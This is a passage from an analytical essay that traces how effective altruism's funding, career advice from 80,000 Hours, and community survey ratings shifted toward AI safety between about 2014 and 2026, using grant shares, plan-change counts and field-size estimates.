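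But the totals count grants by the year Open Philanthropy recommended them, before it did due diligence and signed an agreement, while the AI figures count grants by the year of award. Karnofsky's figure for AI recommendations in 2016 is about $11 million, compared with $6.56 million of awards. The difference roughly equals the sum of two grants included in his figure, $2.4 million for a machine learning institute in Montreal and about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute. The database probably dates both to 2017.

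With the $11 million figure, AI's share in 2016 was up to 11%. The increase is then $9.8 million, of which $4.8 million comes from the larger budget and $5 million from the larger share. This calculation is better for 2016 because both of its 2016 numbers count recommendations. It suggests that AI's share did grow that year, though the 2015 figure still uses award dates.

Other causes were growing quickly at the same time. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a little over $21 million for biosecurity, about $20 million for criminal justice reform and about $15 million for farm animal welfare, so AI was the smallest of its four main programmes. Its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* had set a target of at least $10 million for each of the other three, and had called AI a major priority without promising it a large amount of money. Open Philanthropy did commit staff time to AI, with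 one person working on it full-time and two senior people, including Karnofsky, giving it a significant part of their time.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2021. Open Philanthropy's AI awards reached their highest level yet, but the funds GiveWell raised rose from $293 million in 2020 to $595 million in 2021, according to a GiveWell report quoted by a reader of Maule's tally. GiveWell's increase alone was more than three times the AI total.

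Dollar amounts and shares therefore bear on different criticisms of the movement. The claim that AI crowded out other causes holds only if AI's share of giving rose. Garfinkel's worry, that large sums went out before anyone had examined the reasons, requires only that the dollar amount rose. A funder that quintuples all its grants is still betting more money on AI safety, and someone should have checked the argument for doing so.

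### The problem of the denominator

Todd's 10% also depends on which donors and grants he counted. Each row below changes one of those choices and keeps the rest of his figures the same.

| Version of the 2019 estimate | AI, $ millions | Total, $ millions | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Todd published it | 40 | 416 | 10% |
| Leave out US policy | 40 | 384 | 10% |
| Leave out GiveWell's other donors | 40 | 316 | 13% |
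| Count all community-building and prioritisation money as AI | 66 | 416 | 16% |
| Use only 2019 for AI awards | about 65 | about 441 | 15% |
| Use only 2018 for AI awards | about 10 | about 386 | 2–3% |
| Add $1 billion from donors outside the movement | 40 | 1,416 | 3% |

Leaving out US policy grants hardly changes AI's share in 2019. It matters more in 2016, when criminal justice reform, economic policy, immigration and land use together made up about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Without them, AI's maximum share that year rises from 11% to about 14%. These grants belong in a measure of what the movement's largest funder did with its money, but leaving them out suits Maule's aim of comparing the movement's usual causes.

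Leaving out GiveWell's other donors is defensible. Todd observed that GiveWell attracts many people who will fund only global health. Their money was never available for AI, so it is weak evidence of how people chose when they were weighing the causes against each other. But it does belong in any description of what the movement funds.

Deciding who counts as a donor is harder. Todd left out anyone who did not explicitly give as part of effective altruism, including the Gates Foundation, because otherwise he might have had to add billions of dollars. He admitted that this was "a very vague boundary". A reader of a 2025 update to Maule's tally suggested that most "EA funding" may come from grantmakers missing from the data. Maule would like to count the money charities receive instead, but has found those data much harder to get than he expected.

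In the early years, AI safety's share of giving depended heavily on which donors were counted. In 2015 it was about 6% of Open Philanthropy's giving alone, but about 1% after adding the $110.1 million that GiveWell tracked in donations to its recommended charities. Also counting Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute would raise the share to 8%, but that money did not come from the movement.

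Ordinary members gave less to AI than the large funders did. McAleese estimates that members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least 10% of their income, gave $22.7 million in 2021, about $1 million (4%) of it to AI safety. Any figure for the whole movement mostly reflects Tuna and Moskovitz's money. Open Philanthropy supplied about 62% of Todd's total, and a comment on *EA is underfunding animal advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, puts its share of more recent giving at about two-thirds.

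Community building is hard to classify because the same organisation can be counted as either community building or AI safety. In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy discussed grants to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under effective altruism but classified them as AI. It left the Center for Applied Rationality under effective altruism, while Farquhar counted the center's whole budget as AI safety spending. Some community-building money brought people into AI safety, but much of it supported work on other causes, so the 16% in the table is an upper limit.

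### The share since 2021

Jacco Rubens updated Maule's tally in November 2025 in a new version of *Historical EA funding data*. He combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, which runs the movement's pooled funds, and added totals from Animal Charity Evaluators. He removed duplicates and converted all amounts to 2025 dollars. Unlike Maule, he kept grants that fitted none of the usual causes.

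Rubens first concluded that giving had declined steadily since 2022 and that AI and other longtermist work were drawing money away from global health. He later withdrew some of his conclusions, and the data up to 2024 give little support to the claim about global health. A reader calculated that giving to global health fell by 9% between 2022 and 2024, while longtermist giving fell by 13%. Within Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants, however, Rubens found that funding for AI rose while funding for other risks stayed about the same.

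Rubens's figures for 2025 were far too low. GiveWell's records looked complete only to the end of June, so he doubled the first-half total to get about $195 million. GiveWell committed $418 million that year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Rubens added the missing money and further donors to a second chart, and warned that its figures for 2024 and 2025 are not comparable with those for earlier years.

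The database will probably remain incomplete. It generally leaves out money that other donors give on the funder's advice, which was about 15% of the funds the funder raised or directed in 2024 (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Berger, the funder's chief executive, called the database an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the funder's work. The *EA Grants Database*, a website launched in February 2026, has the same gap because it relies on what funders publish.

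Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That puts the 2024 total at roughly $650 million. Technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, or from about 7% of the total to about 16%.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a wider definition that also includes security and field-building, and reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. That puts AI's share at about 26% in 2024 and up to 35% in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) adds another fund for catastrophic risks and reports about $400 million for 2025, though the amount that went to unpublished grants is unknown.

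The wider definition also casts doubt on McAleese's 12%. Open Philanthropy awarded roughly $216 million for AI risk from 2015 to 2021, so his $336 million leaves about $120 million for 2022 to 2024, less than Coefficient Giving reports committing in 2024 alone.

A fair comparison with 2019 has to use the wide definition for both years. Even if all of Todd's community-building line came from Open Philanthropy and counted as AI, AI would have received at most 24% of the funder's giving in 2017 to 2019. The share was about 35% in 2025, so it has very likely risen, but by much less than comparing Todd's 10% with 35% suggests.

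The 2026 totals are incomplete, and the whole budget is growing again. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it calls a "one-off surge". It gave GiveWell's charities $87 million in 2024, so its global health giving through GiveWell is growing even faster than its giving to AI.

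## Career advice and career changes

A few people at one foundation can move millions of dollars, while careers move only when individuals change their own plans. 80,000 Hours tried to influence those plans by ranking the world's problems and advising readers who wanted to work on them, and it counted the readers who changed course as a result. Its old pages are good evidence of what it recommended at each date, but weaker evidence of how many people followed its advice.

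### The list before 2016

Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, recalls that 80,000 Hours initially focused on global health. By January 2014 it had a scored list of eleven causes. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) gave each one marks from 1 to 5, and these were the first six:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
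| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

AI safety didn't have its own row in the table. It came up only under global catastrophic risks, where 80,000 Hours listed artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking) alongside synthetic biology and distributed manufacturing. 80,000 Hours took seriously the idea that such technologies might pose some of the largest risks, though it called this an unusual view. Tractability counted most against catastrophic risks, because 80,000 Hours thought it was hugely uncertain which interventions would reduce them.

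The scores only compared the causes with each other. 80,000 Hours called them informed guesses, left out its full reasoning and told readers not to rely heavily on the order. It also acknowledged that it might be biased, because it and its parent charity worked on both of the leading causes.

80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges* probably dates from 2015, because it puts funding for work on AI risk at a couple of million dollars, close to Farquhar's totals for 2014 and 2015. The four challenges were extreme poverty, factory farming, global catastrophic risks and working out how to have the greatest impact. 80,000 Hours chose them because they had the most support in its community, so the list described the community's views more than it ranked the causes. It singled out AI among the catastrophic risks, reporting that more and more people thought it was the most important field to focus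 on. It also recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and said that AI might not be the most immediately pressing issue.

80,000 Hours was steering people towards AI safety before AI reached the top of its list of priority problems. In its annual review for 2016, it reported that in 2015 it had identified technical AI safety researchers as one of the community's most pressing shortages and had written a career review of the job. By the end of 2016, it said, it had found 46 people who had studied a relevant subject, worried about existential risk, wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of its advice. It had also found a machine learning researcher to mentor them.

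### First place in 2016, a full profile in 2017

In 2016, probably in the spring, 80,000 Hours changed how it scored problems. Its forum post announcing the new method mentioned a recent rewrite of its profile of global priorities research, which *Why and how to work on cause prioritisation research* (2016) announced in April. The new rubric was logarithmic, with two points for each factor of ten. One change probably helped AI safety. Neglectedness now counted only resources intended for a problem, so work that made AI systems more reliable as a side effect of building a product no longer lowered the score.

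That year 80,000 Hours added nine problem profiles and scored every problem on its list, ranking AI first. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that AI was rated over a thousand times more promising than developing-world health, the lowest-rated area. Readers could change the assumptions in an online quiz and get a different ranking.

80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $10 million a year on AI safety and $300 billion on global health. That 30,000-fold difference is worth about nine points on the rubric, although the minimum score of zero may have reduced this slightly. Neglectedness alone could therefore account for a thousandfold lead, which is worth six points. On scale, AI scored only one point higher than ending extreme poverty. AI ranked first mainly because so few people were working on it, which is much easier to check than the chance of a catastrophe.

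80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, from June 2025, still gives 2016 as the date. The version of the list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reposted is worded more loosely, with AI and catastrophic pandemics both described as "top issues" since that year. The 2016 scores support the update's stronger claim.

The first full-length case for the ranking seems to be a profile by Robert Wiblin, who forecast the field's spending for 2017 in it. He scored the problem like this:

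| Factor | Score | Estimate behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1% to 10% risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% |

The full profile therefore came after the ranking, but probably by only a few months. According to 80,000 Hours' current career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the organisation wrote in 2016 that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes, so some shorter discussion of AI already existed. It may have been one of that year's nine profiles. 80,000 Hours was also sometimes slow to publish its work. Its April 2016 profile of global priorities research drew on a 2014 investigation.

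Wiblin called his account of the arguments a brief summary and referred readers who wanted more to *Superintelligence*. His named sources included Bostrom, the donor Jaan Tallinn, the head of MIRI and several researchers, nearly all of whom worked on AI risk or funded that work. He set out objections, such as the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI would surpass people too gradually for any one actor to become dangerous. He then wrote that 80,000 Hours was not the best qualified to judge but mostly agreed with the people who were more worried. This approach is reasonable for career advice but less useful for judging whether the arguments hold up, because it relies on the literature that Garfinkel found thin.

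The ranking could hold even if the scores were far off, though. Garfinkel's 2020 estimate of the risk, 0.1% to 1% within a century, is a tenth of Wiblin's, although Garfinkel was estimating existential catastrophe and Wiblin any "serious catastrophe". Substituting it takes two points off the scale score and reduces the lead over global health from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. The guess about solvability would also have to be 100 times too high to eliminate the remaining lead. That guess is the least certain of the three, and it isn't obvious how anyone could have checked it in 2017.

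### How the list changed afterwards

The scores may not have mattered much to 80,000 Hours. Arden Koehler, who later ran the website and had the final say on the rankings, wrote on the forum that the organisation had stopped publishing numbers because they suggested misleading precision and the estimates behind them weren't driving its views. She started from the previous list and combined, without a formula, the opinions of staff and outside advisers, which she collected partly through unpublished surveys.

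Koehler also wrote that 80,000 Hours more often adjusted a problem's position without first redoing its article, though the new position might then prompt a rewrite. She was describing a later period and said the process had changed over the years, so her account doesn't cover 2016. But it fits what happened with AI, which 80,000 Hours ranked top before it published Wiblin's profile.

The forum post *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k* compared the verbal ratings of AI, nuclear security and factory farming, and criticized the list because some lower-ranked problems seemed to have ratings comparable to those above them. Each list is also the starting point for the next, which makes the rankings somewhat slow to change. AI needed a strong case to reach first place in 2016 but could stay there unless someone made a strong case against it.

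Between 2016 and 2021, the top of 80,000 Hours' list of priority problems changed less than the rest. Its annual review for 2018 (80,000 Hours, 2019) lists five problems as its main focus: AI, biological risks, global priorities research, building effective altruism and improving how institutions make decisions. Poverty and factory farming, two of its four big challenges a few years earlier, were no longer among them. In its review for 2020, 80,000 Hours still called AI safety its top priority.

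In August 2022, six years after ranking AI first, 80,000 Hours published Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, its longest and most in-depth problem profile. It estimated about a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI within a century and put 2020 spending on reducing the worst risks at around $50 million. Hilton gave no numerical scores, but they can be calculated with the 2017 rubric. A 10% risk raises scale from 15 to 16, while the fivefold rise in spending lowers neglectedness from 8 to about 6.6. If solvability stayed at 4, the total would have fallen only from 27 to 26.6, because the higher risk estimate offset most of the drop in neglectedness.

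### What plan changes measured

80,000 Hours measured its effect on people by counting plan changes, which were cases where someone reported switching paths because of its advice and expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to how much good they thought the advice had caused beyond what the person would have done anyway. At the end of 2017 they added ratings of 100 and 1,000. In a random sample of thirty changes rated 1 in 2016, the most common was a pledge to give away 10% of income. Changes rated 10 usually involved someone getting into one of the careers 80,000 Hours most recommended.

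At first, few of the career changes that 80,000 Hours rated 10 involved AI. It sorted 32 of them from 2015 and 2016 by destination. Two people had gone into AI safety research, one into building up the field and one into graduate study in machine learning. Sixteen had joined effective altruist organisations.

In 2017 the number of new career plan changes that 80,000 Hours rated 10 rose from 19 to 50. Its *Annual review December 2017* reports that technical AI safety was the year's largest focus. More than fifteen people were in graduate school, aiming for technical safety research because of 80,000 Hours, and five had moved towards AI policy or strategy. Others had gone into operations and management at AI research organisations.

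These figures put AI's share of the 50 at between 17 and 35 people. More than fifteen plus five makes at least 21, but the graduate students are a running total and as many as four may belong to earlier years, so the minimum is 17. The maximum excludes nine people who had joined effective altruist organisations, four who had taken up "earning to give" (high-paid work in order to donate) and at least two who had chosen biological risks.

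| Destination | 2015–16, out of 32 | 2017, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, including study and support roles | 4 | 17 to 35 |
| Effective altruist organisations | 16 | 9 |
| Earning to give | 5 | 4 |
| Biological risks | 0 | at least 2 |
| Large donors, student groups, other | 7 | – |

Even by the lowest estimate, AI's share rose from 13% to 34%. Some of the rise came from 80,000 Hours' choice of which readers to help. In 2017 it stopped giving workshops, put two full-time staff on individual advice and drew up its first explicit list of priority paths, which included AI safety policy and strategy. It also ended its AI profile with an invitation for readers who wanted to work in the field. About 3,000 people viewed the profile each month, and one or two of them turned out to be excellent candidates for advice.

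Few of the site's visitors in September 2017 went on to get advice. Of 162,640 visitors, 3,042 spent at least five minutes on a problem profile or career review. Staff received 225 applications for advice, judged 43 of the applicants worth advising, and spoke to 41 people. They expected four of those conversations to lead to a rating of 10 within six months, and eight within eighteen months.

More than half of the people who changed plans to do technical safety work were in their early to mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and had heard of effective altruism but were not active in it. They read the 80,000 Hours material on AI safety, found it more concrete about what to do next than anything else, and applied for advice. For this group, at least, the organisation's writing came before the career change.

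Many of the people who changed their plans were not yet doing the work. 80,000 Hours estimated that 30% of the 2017 group had not yet passed any milestone, such as getting into a graduate programme, another 30% were still gathering skills, and 40% were already having an impact. That last share was down from 72% of the 2016 group because so many of the newcomers were heading into research.

The recorded dates are also late. On average, people reported changes rated 10 about two years after first engaging with the website, so a typical member of the 2017 group began reading in 2015, before AI reached first place. 80,000 Hours dated each change to the month it heard about it, and some of the jumps during 2017 came from months when staff made an extra effort to find out about changes. The real rise was probably smoother and a little earlier than the recorded one.

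### After 2017

The review for 2018 restates the whole series under the new ratings:

| New plan changes | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 10 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 |
| Rated 100 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The 19 changes originally recorded for 2016 are the sum of the 16 and the 3 in that year's column. In 2018 the number of changes rated 10 fell by a quarter, which 80,000 Hours attributed partly to stricter marking. It recorded as many 100s that year as in all previous years together. All the 100s and most of the 10s were in global catastrophic risks or "meta" work such as movement building. The review gives no separate figure for AI.

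Its examples include a lawyer who had been earning to give. The lawyer left to help run the Centre for Effective Altruism, advised OpenAI on policy and then joined CSET, which Open Philanthropy had just funded. Open Philanthropy also supplied half of what 80,000 Hours raised in its 2017 funding round. Money and careers were moving through the same few institutions, so the grant records and the plan changes are not independent evidence that many people had come to the same view.

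Ben Garfinkel's career change was among the highest-rated in the 2016 review. He was about to graduate from Yale and was considering further study in quantum cryptography when he met an 80,000 Hours staff member at an event, who told him that AI risks deserved to be taken seriously and recommended *Superintelligence*. He read the book and then took a research job within the movement. Two years later he gave the talk in which he asked whether the case for focusing on AI was good enough.

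80,000 Hours had also overrated its own influence. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes how Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, followed up with some of the people behind the top career changes in the 2018 review. Some of them credited 80,000 Hours with a much smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. Five changes rated 100 or more also failed a stricter test. 80,000 Hours replaced the rating system during 2019, so this series stops at 2018 and doesn't cover 2019 to 2021.

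Cotra's finding matters a lot for deciding whether to fund 80,000 Hours but much less for dating the shift to AI, because a student who would have gone into AI safety without any advice still went into it. The error is in how much of the movement of people to credit to 80,000 Hours, since friends, local groups and books were also encouraging the same people to go into AI safety.

### How many people worked on AI safety

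Several people have tried to count everyone in the field, however they got there.

| Estimate | Year | Number | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | 2017 | under 100 | People anywhere working directly on making AI safe |
| Garfinkel | 2018 | under 100 | People working on AI safety and governance with the very long run in mind |
| Todd, for 80,000 Hours | 2019 | about 430 | Highly engaged members of the movement, estimated from what survey respondents said they worked on |
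| Hilton | 2022 | about 300 | People working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe |
| 80,000 Hours | recent | about 1,000 | People working on AI alignment and control |

The 2019 estimate of the field's size counts a different population from the others, so plotting them all as one line would wrongly show the field quadrupling in a year, shrinking by almost a third and then tripling.

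Todd started from the 2019 EA Survey, which asked people which problems they were working on and let them choose several. He scaled the answers to add up to 100%, so if 100 people gave 150 answers and 27 of those were AI, he would record 18% for AI, although 27% of the people did some work on it. His actual figure for AI was also 18%, among respondents who rated their engagement at 5 out of 5. He multiplied it by about 2,357 people to get 430.

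In October 2021 Todd corrected his multiplier of roughly 2,300. He had taken it as the number of people at engagement level 5, but it was the number at level 4 or 5, so the 430 applies a percentage from the most engaged group to a wider one. This makes little difference to the 430 as an estimate for both levels, because Todd had checked the people at level 4 and found their answers very similar. But the number of people at level 5 working on AI must be well below 430. The 18% is more reliable than the 430.

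The survey question is also much looser than Hilton's definition. Respondents could count as working on AI while studying for a relevant degree or spending one day a week on it. Hilton counted only work aimed at existential risk, and he left out people who were still building skills or contributing indirectly, including himself while he wrote the profile. About two-thirds of the 300 people in his total did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy and advocacy.

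His data came from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. He warned that it might miss some organisations, count some people twice or include people who had left, and he gave a 90% range of about 100 to 1,500. One reader who had met many effective altruists with an AI focus found the estimate of 300 surprisingly low, which would make sense if many of them were students.

The fairest comparison is between the two 80,000 Hours profiles, because both estimate the number of direct workers. They suggest that the field at least tripled in five years, or grew by about 25% a year. But the bottom of Hilton's range is 100, about where Wiblin started, so the two estimates are also consistent with very little growth. Garfinkel's figure adds little, since it may repeat Wiblin's.

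The early counts still help show how many people were moving toward AI safety. In 2016, when the whole field had fewer than 100 people, 80,000 Hours knew of 46 who hoped to become technical safety researchers. The field would change noticeably even if not many of them succeeded, so a few dozen plan changes could amount to a substantial commitment.

### People and money compared

In 2019, AI accounted for 18% of the most engaged members' work and, by Todd's estimate, 10% of the movement's money. Global health accounted for 6% of the work and 44% of the money. Excluding GiveWell's other donors raises AI's share of the money only to 13%.

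Todd's figures work out at about $93,000 a year per person working on AI and about $1.4 million per person working on global health. Global health money mostly buys things like malaria nets for very large numbers of people, so a few staff can direct a lot of it, while AI safety money mostly pays for researchers. Even if effective altruists were equally convinced by both causes, they would end up with more of their people in AI and more of their money in health.

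80,000 Hours also published an estimate combining money and careers, which put AI at 13% of the movement's total resources in 2019. It relied on Todd's guess that a year of a member's work was worth $100,000 on average, which he warned could be off by a factor of ten. AI's share would be 10% at $10,000 a year and 17% at $1 million. All three shares are well under half, but careers had moved further toward AI than money had.

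### Did 80,000 Hours push AI too hard?

In November 2019 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accused 80,000 Hours of "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". The critic objected that its main advice article dismissed global poverty and animal welfare in a sentence for not focusing on the long term, and that hardly any of the article's readers could do technical safety research. The critic also noticed that many safety researchers no longer expected a sudden leap in AI abilities, yet the leading organisations seemed more confident than ever that AI was the top cause, a pattern Garfinkel calls justification drift.

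80,000 Hours replied that only two of the article's nine priority career paths were directly about AI safety. It also stressed personal fit and said it had begun recording an interview with Garfinkel, which came out the following summer.

The count of paths was accurate but weak evidence of AI's importance, because it gave each path equal weight whether it attracted one reader or fifty. 80,000 Hours' own reviews suggested that AI mattered more than its two-ninths share of the paths implied. At least a third of the top-rated career changes in 2017 were in AI. The 2018 review's example of a typical strong applicant for advice was a computer science graduate who had read the organisation's AI safety material and wanted help getting into a relevant graduate programme.

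In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, a staff member at 80,000 Hours, informally polled several highly engaged members of the effective altruism movement about what they thought the organisation believed, then asked his colleagues the same questions about their own views. The members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist careers, two to five times more highly than the staff did. They also thought it wanted about twice as much of the movement's labour to go into AI as the staff did. 80,000 Hours lists this misunderstanding among its own mistakes and dates it to roughly 2017 to 2019.

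The poll was small and informal, and it compared AI only with other longtermist work, so it isn't relevant to the critic's complaint about poverty and animals. But it suggests that some people may have moved into AI because 80,000 Hours recommended the field more strongly than it intended.

80,000 Hours responded by publishing wider lists of problems and careers and by airing Garfinkel's doubts. It decided against a post announcing that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because an earlier attempt to correct its message about earning to give had pushed readers much too far the other way. By July 2022 it thought it had overcorrected anyway, and that its recent articles probably understated how highly it ranked AI.

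In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the transition to AGI go well, because it now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. It kept its existing articles online and still listed other jobs, though it held them to a higher standard, and it planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It said that its investment in AI had until then varied over the years and between programmes. AI's first place in 2016 therefore did not mean that it got most of the organisation's attention.

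One reader welcomed 80,000 Hours' new focus but wanted it under a separate name, arguing that no newer group could soon replace a trusted adviser that covered every cause. A staff member replied that the organization had told people for many years that AI was its top problem, so the change was smaller than it looked. Another commenter thought 80,000 Hours had largely narrowed to catastrophic risks years earlier, and its 2018 review suggests the same.

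80,000 Hours has also broadened its reasons for the ranking. In its June 2025 update, it acknowledged that its AI profile had mainly concerned systems whose goals conflict with human interests, the kind of accident risk Garfinkel had scrutinised. It added a separate entry, near the top of the list, on people using AI to seize power. In the list that Small Wars Journal reposted in January 2026, power-seeking AI systems rank first, extreme concentration of power among people second, and global health eighth out of nine.

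## Surveys of the community and of its leaders

A few dozen people at a handful of organisations decided the grants and rankings. The EA Survey is the best evidence on whether ordinary members also moved toward AI safety, because thousands of them have rated AI against other causes in it. From 2017, the movement's leaders answered separate polls about causes.

### Who answers the EA Survey

Nobody keeps a list of effective altruists, so the survey organisers can't draw a random sample and instead advertise as widely as they can. McGeoch and Hurford (2017) describe how volunteers contacted over 300 people and groups between 19 April and 16 June 2017, spreading the link through newsletters, Facebook groups, forums and blogs. Respondents counted as effective altruists if they agreed that the label could "however loosely" describe them, and they were told to say yes if they broadly accepted the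 movement's core ideas, even if they disliked the name. Someone who had read one book therefore counted as much as someone who ran an organisation.

The results depend on who sees the link. McGeoch and Hurford give an invented example in which a blog has 500 effective altruist readers, all men, and a Facebook group has 1,000, all women. If 400 of the men and 100 of the women respond, the sample is 80% male, although the population is 33% male. In the real 2017 data, people who arrived through different channels had similar incomes and donations but favoured different causes, so this kind of error could distort the cause ratings. *EA Survey 2019 Series* adds that the sample leans towards subscribers to the movement's own media.

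The mix of channels through which people came to effective altruism also changed a great deal. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues counted 813 effective altruists, of whom 288 (35%) had come through the LessWrong forum. In 2017, only 19 of 856 (about 2%) had. LessWrong members rate AI more highly than other respondents do, so their smaller share should have lowered AI's rating, but the rating rose. The change was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because one of the main sources in 2017 was Slate Star Codex, a blog with many of the same readers.

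### What the question measures

In 2014 respondents ticked every cause they supported. Of the 813, 579 ticked poverty (71%) and 332 ticked AI (41%), though the LessWrong contingent must have raised AI's figure. Since 2015 they have rated each cause on a five-point scale:

1. It should receive no resources.
2. It isn't a priority but should receive some resources.
3. It deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities.
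4. It should be a near-top priority.
5. It should be the top priority.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* reports that 403 respondents chose several top priorities, although the form told them to choose only one.

The list of causes keeps changing too. AI, global poverty, animal welfare, climate change, cause prioritisation and "meta" work have been on every list. The 2015 and 2017 lists also had politics and a single entry for the far future apart from AI. In 2018 the organisers replaced that entry with narrower ones, such as biosecurity and nuclear security, and in 2020 they added movement building and "broad longtermism". The meaning of "AI" on the form stayed the same, but respondents who cared about the long-term future in general had one alternative to it in 2017 and several in 2018.

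There was no survey in 2016. The 2015 wave opened in November 2015 and the next in April 2017. Between them, 80,000 Hours ranked AI first and Open Philanthropy made its grants to the Berkeley centre and OpenAI, so the survey has no data for the period when the movement's institutions made some of their most important decisions about AI.

### The ratings from 2015 to 2020

| Wave | Respondents | Poverty: top priority | AI: top priority | Poverty: top or near-top | AI: top or near-top | AI's rank |
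|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,352 | 37% | at most 9.4% | – | – | third or lower |
| 2017 | about 1,450 | 41% | 16% | – | about 45% | third |
| 2018 | 2,455 | – | – | 65% | 31–48% | second |
| 2019 | at least 1,687 | – | – | 62% | 44–49% | third |
| 2020 | – | – | – | – | – | joint second |

Poverty ranked first in every wave. The ranks up to 2019 are based on top-priority votes, and the 2020 rank is based on average ratings. The 2015 figures come from *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, where cause prioritisation came second with 9.4%, so AI had at most 9.4%. The 45% for 2017 is a weighted average of 62.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area, where 3.7% of respondents lived, and 44.6% everywhere else. For 2018 and 2019, Rethink Priorities gave ranges that cover several causes, and the figure for AI falls somewhere within them.

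Average ratings show the trend most clearly. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* compared them across survey years and found that AI risk had risen since 2015, while global poverty had steadily fallen. Poverty was still the highest-rated cause in 2020, significantly ahead of AI and cause prioritisation, which were level.

The table seems to contradict this, because poverty's share of top-priority votes rises from 37% to 41% between 2015 and 2017. But the two percentages may have different bases. The 2015 summary gives the 37% as a share of everyone sampled, while it gives other results as a share of those who answered, who were only about half the sample. If many people also skipped the cause question, poverty's share among those who answered it was well above 37%. The same correction would raise the 9.4% ceiling for AI, so comparing 9.4% with 16% is a risky way to measure AI's rise.

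Much of the early change was a decline in opposition. *EA Survey 2017 Series* (McCormick 2017) reported that the share of respondents who wanted no resources to go to AI had dropped from about 16% to about 6%. If ten in every hundred respondents raise their rating from 1 to 3, the average rises by 0.2 even if no one new calls AI a priority. This helps explain why the average kept rising while the share who put AI in the top two categories was about the same in 2019 as in 2017.

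The most popular cause also depends on how causes are grouped. While correcting the axes of the charts in McCormick's post, the survey team accidentally inserted the wrong chart, and a reader concluded from it that more people had put the long-run future first than poverty. The corrected counts were 601 for poverty, 237 for AI and 150 for the rest of the far future, so poverty led even with the last two combined. Two years later, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked people to pick just one of five broad areas, and the long-term future, which included all catastrophic risks, was the most popular with 41%. Poverty was still the most popular single cause on that year's detailed list.

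### Changed minds or changed members

Average support for AI safety could rise either because members changed their minds or because people who cared about AI joined while people who cared about poverty left. The difference matters a lot for the charge against the movement, since only the first involves persuasion.

Hurford and Barnett (2017) had a way to observe persuasion directly. Using scrambled email addresses, they found 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys and compared each person's two answers. They published percentages, which convert to these head counts:

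| Change between 2015 and 2017 | Raised | Lowered | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, into or out of "top or near-top" | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| AI, into or out of "top" | 24 | 13 | +11 |
| Poverty, into or out of "top or near-top" | 9 | 17 | −8 |
| Poverty, into or out of "top" | 11 | 35 | −24 |

The 36 people who moved AI up into the top two categories are about a fifth of the group. Another 7 moved it down out of those categories, so 23% moved it into or out of the top two. The number who changed their rating of AI at all must have been higher, perhaps much higher, because these counts leave out other changes, such as from "no resources" to "significant resources."

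The counts are small, so chance could explain some of the shifts. If every switch were a coin toss, a split as lopsided as 36 to 7 would occur about once in 100,000 tries. The 24-to-13 split over first place would occur about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that people were making AI their top cause. Poverty's loss of first places (35 against 11) is very unlikely to be chance, but its loss of "top or near-top" ratings could easily be. Respondents mostly kept poverty near the top of their lists and moved AI up to a similar position.

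The 184 responses show that some people were persuaded, but not how many people the movement lost. The group is only 8% of the 2015 sample, and its members had to stay interested for a year and a half and fill in a long form twice, so it includes nobody who left.

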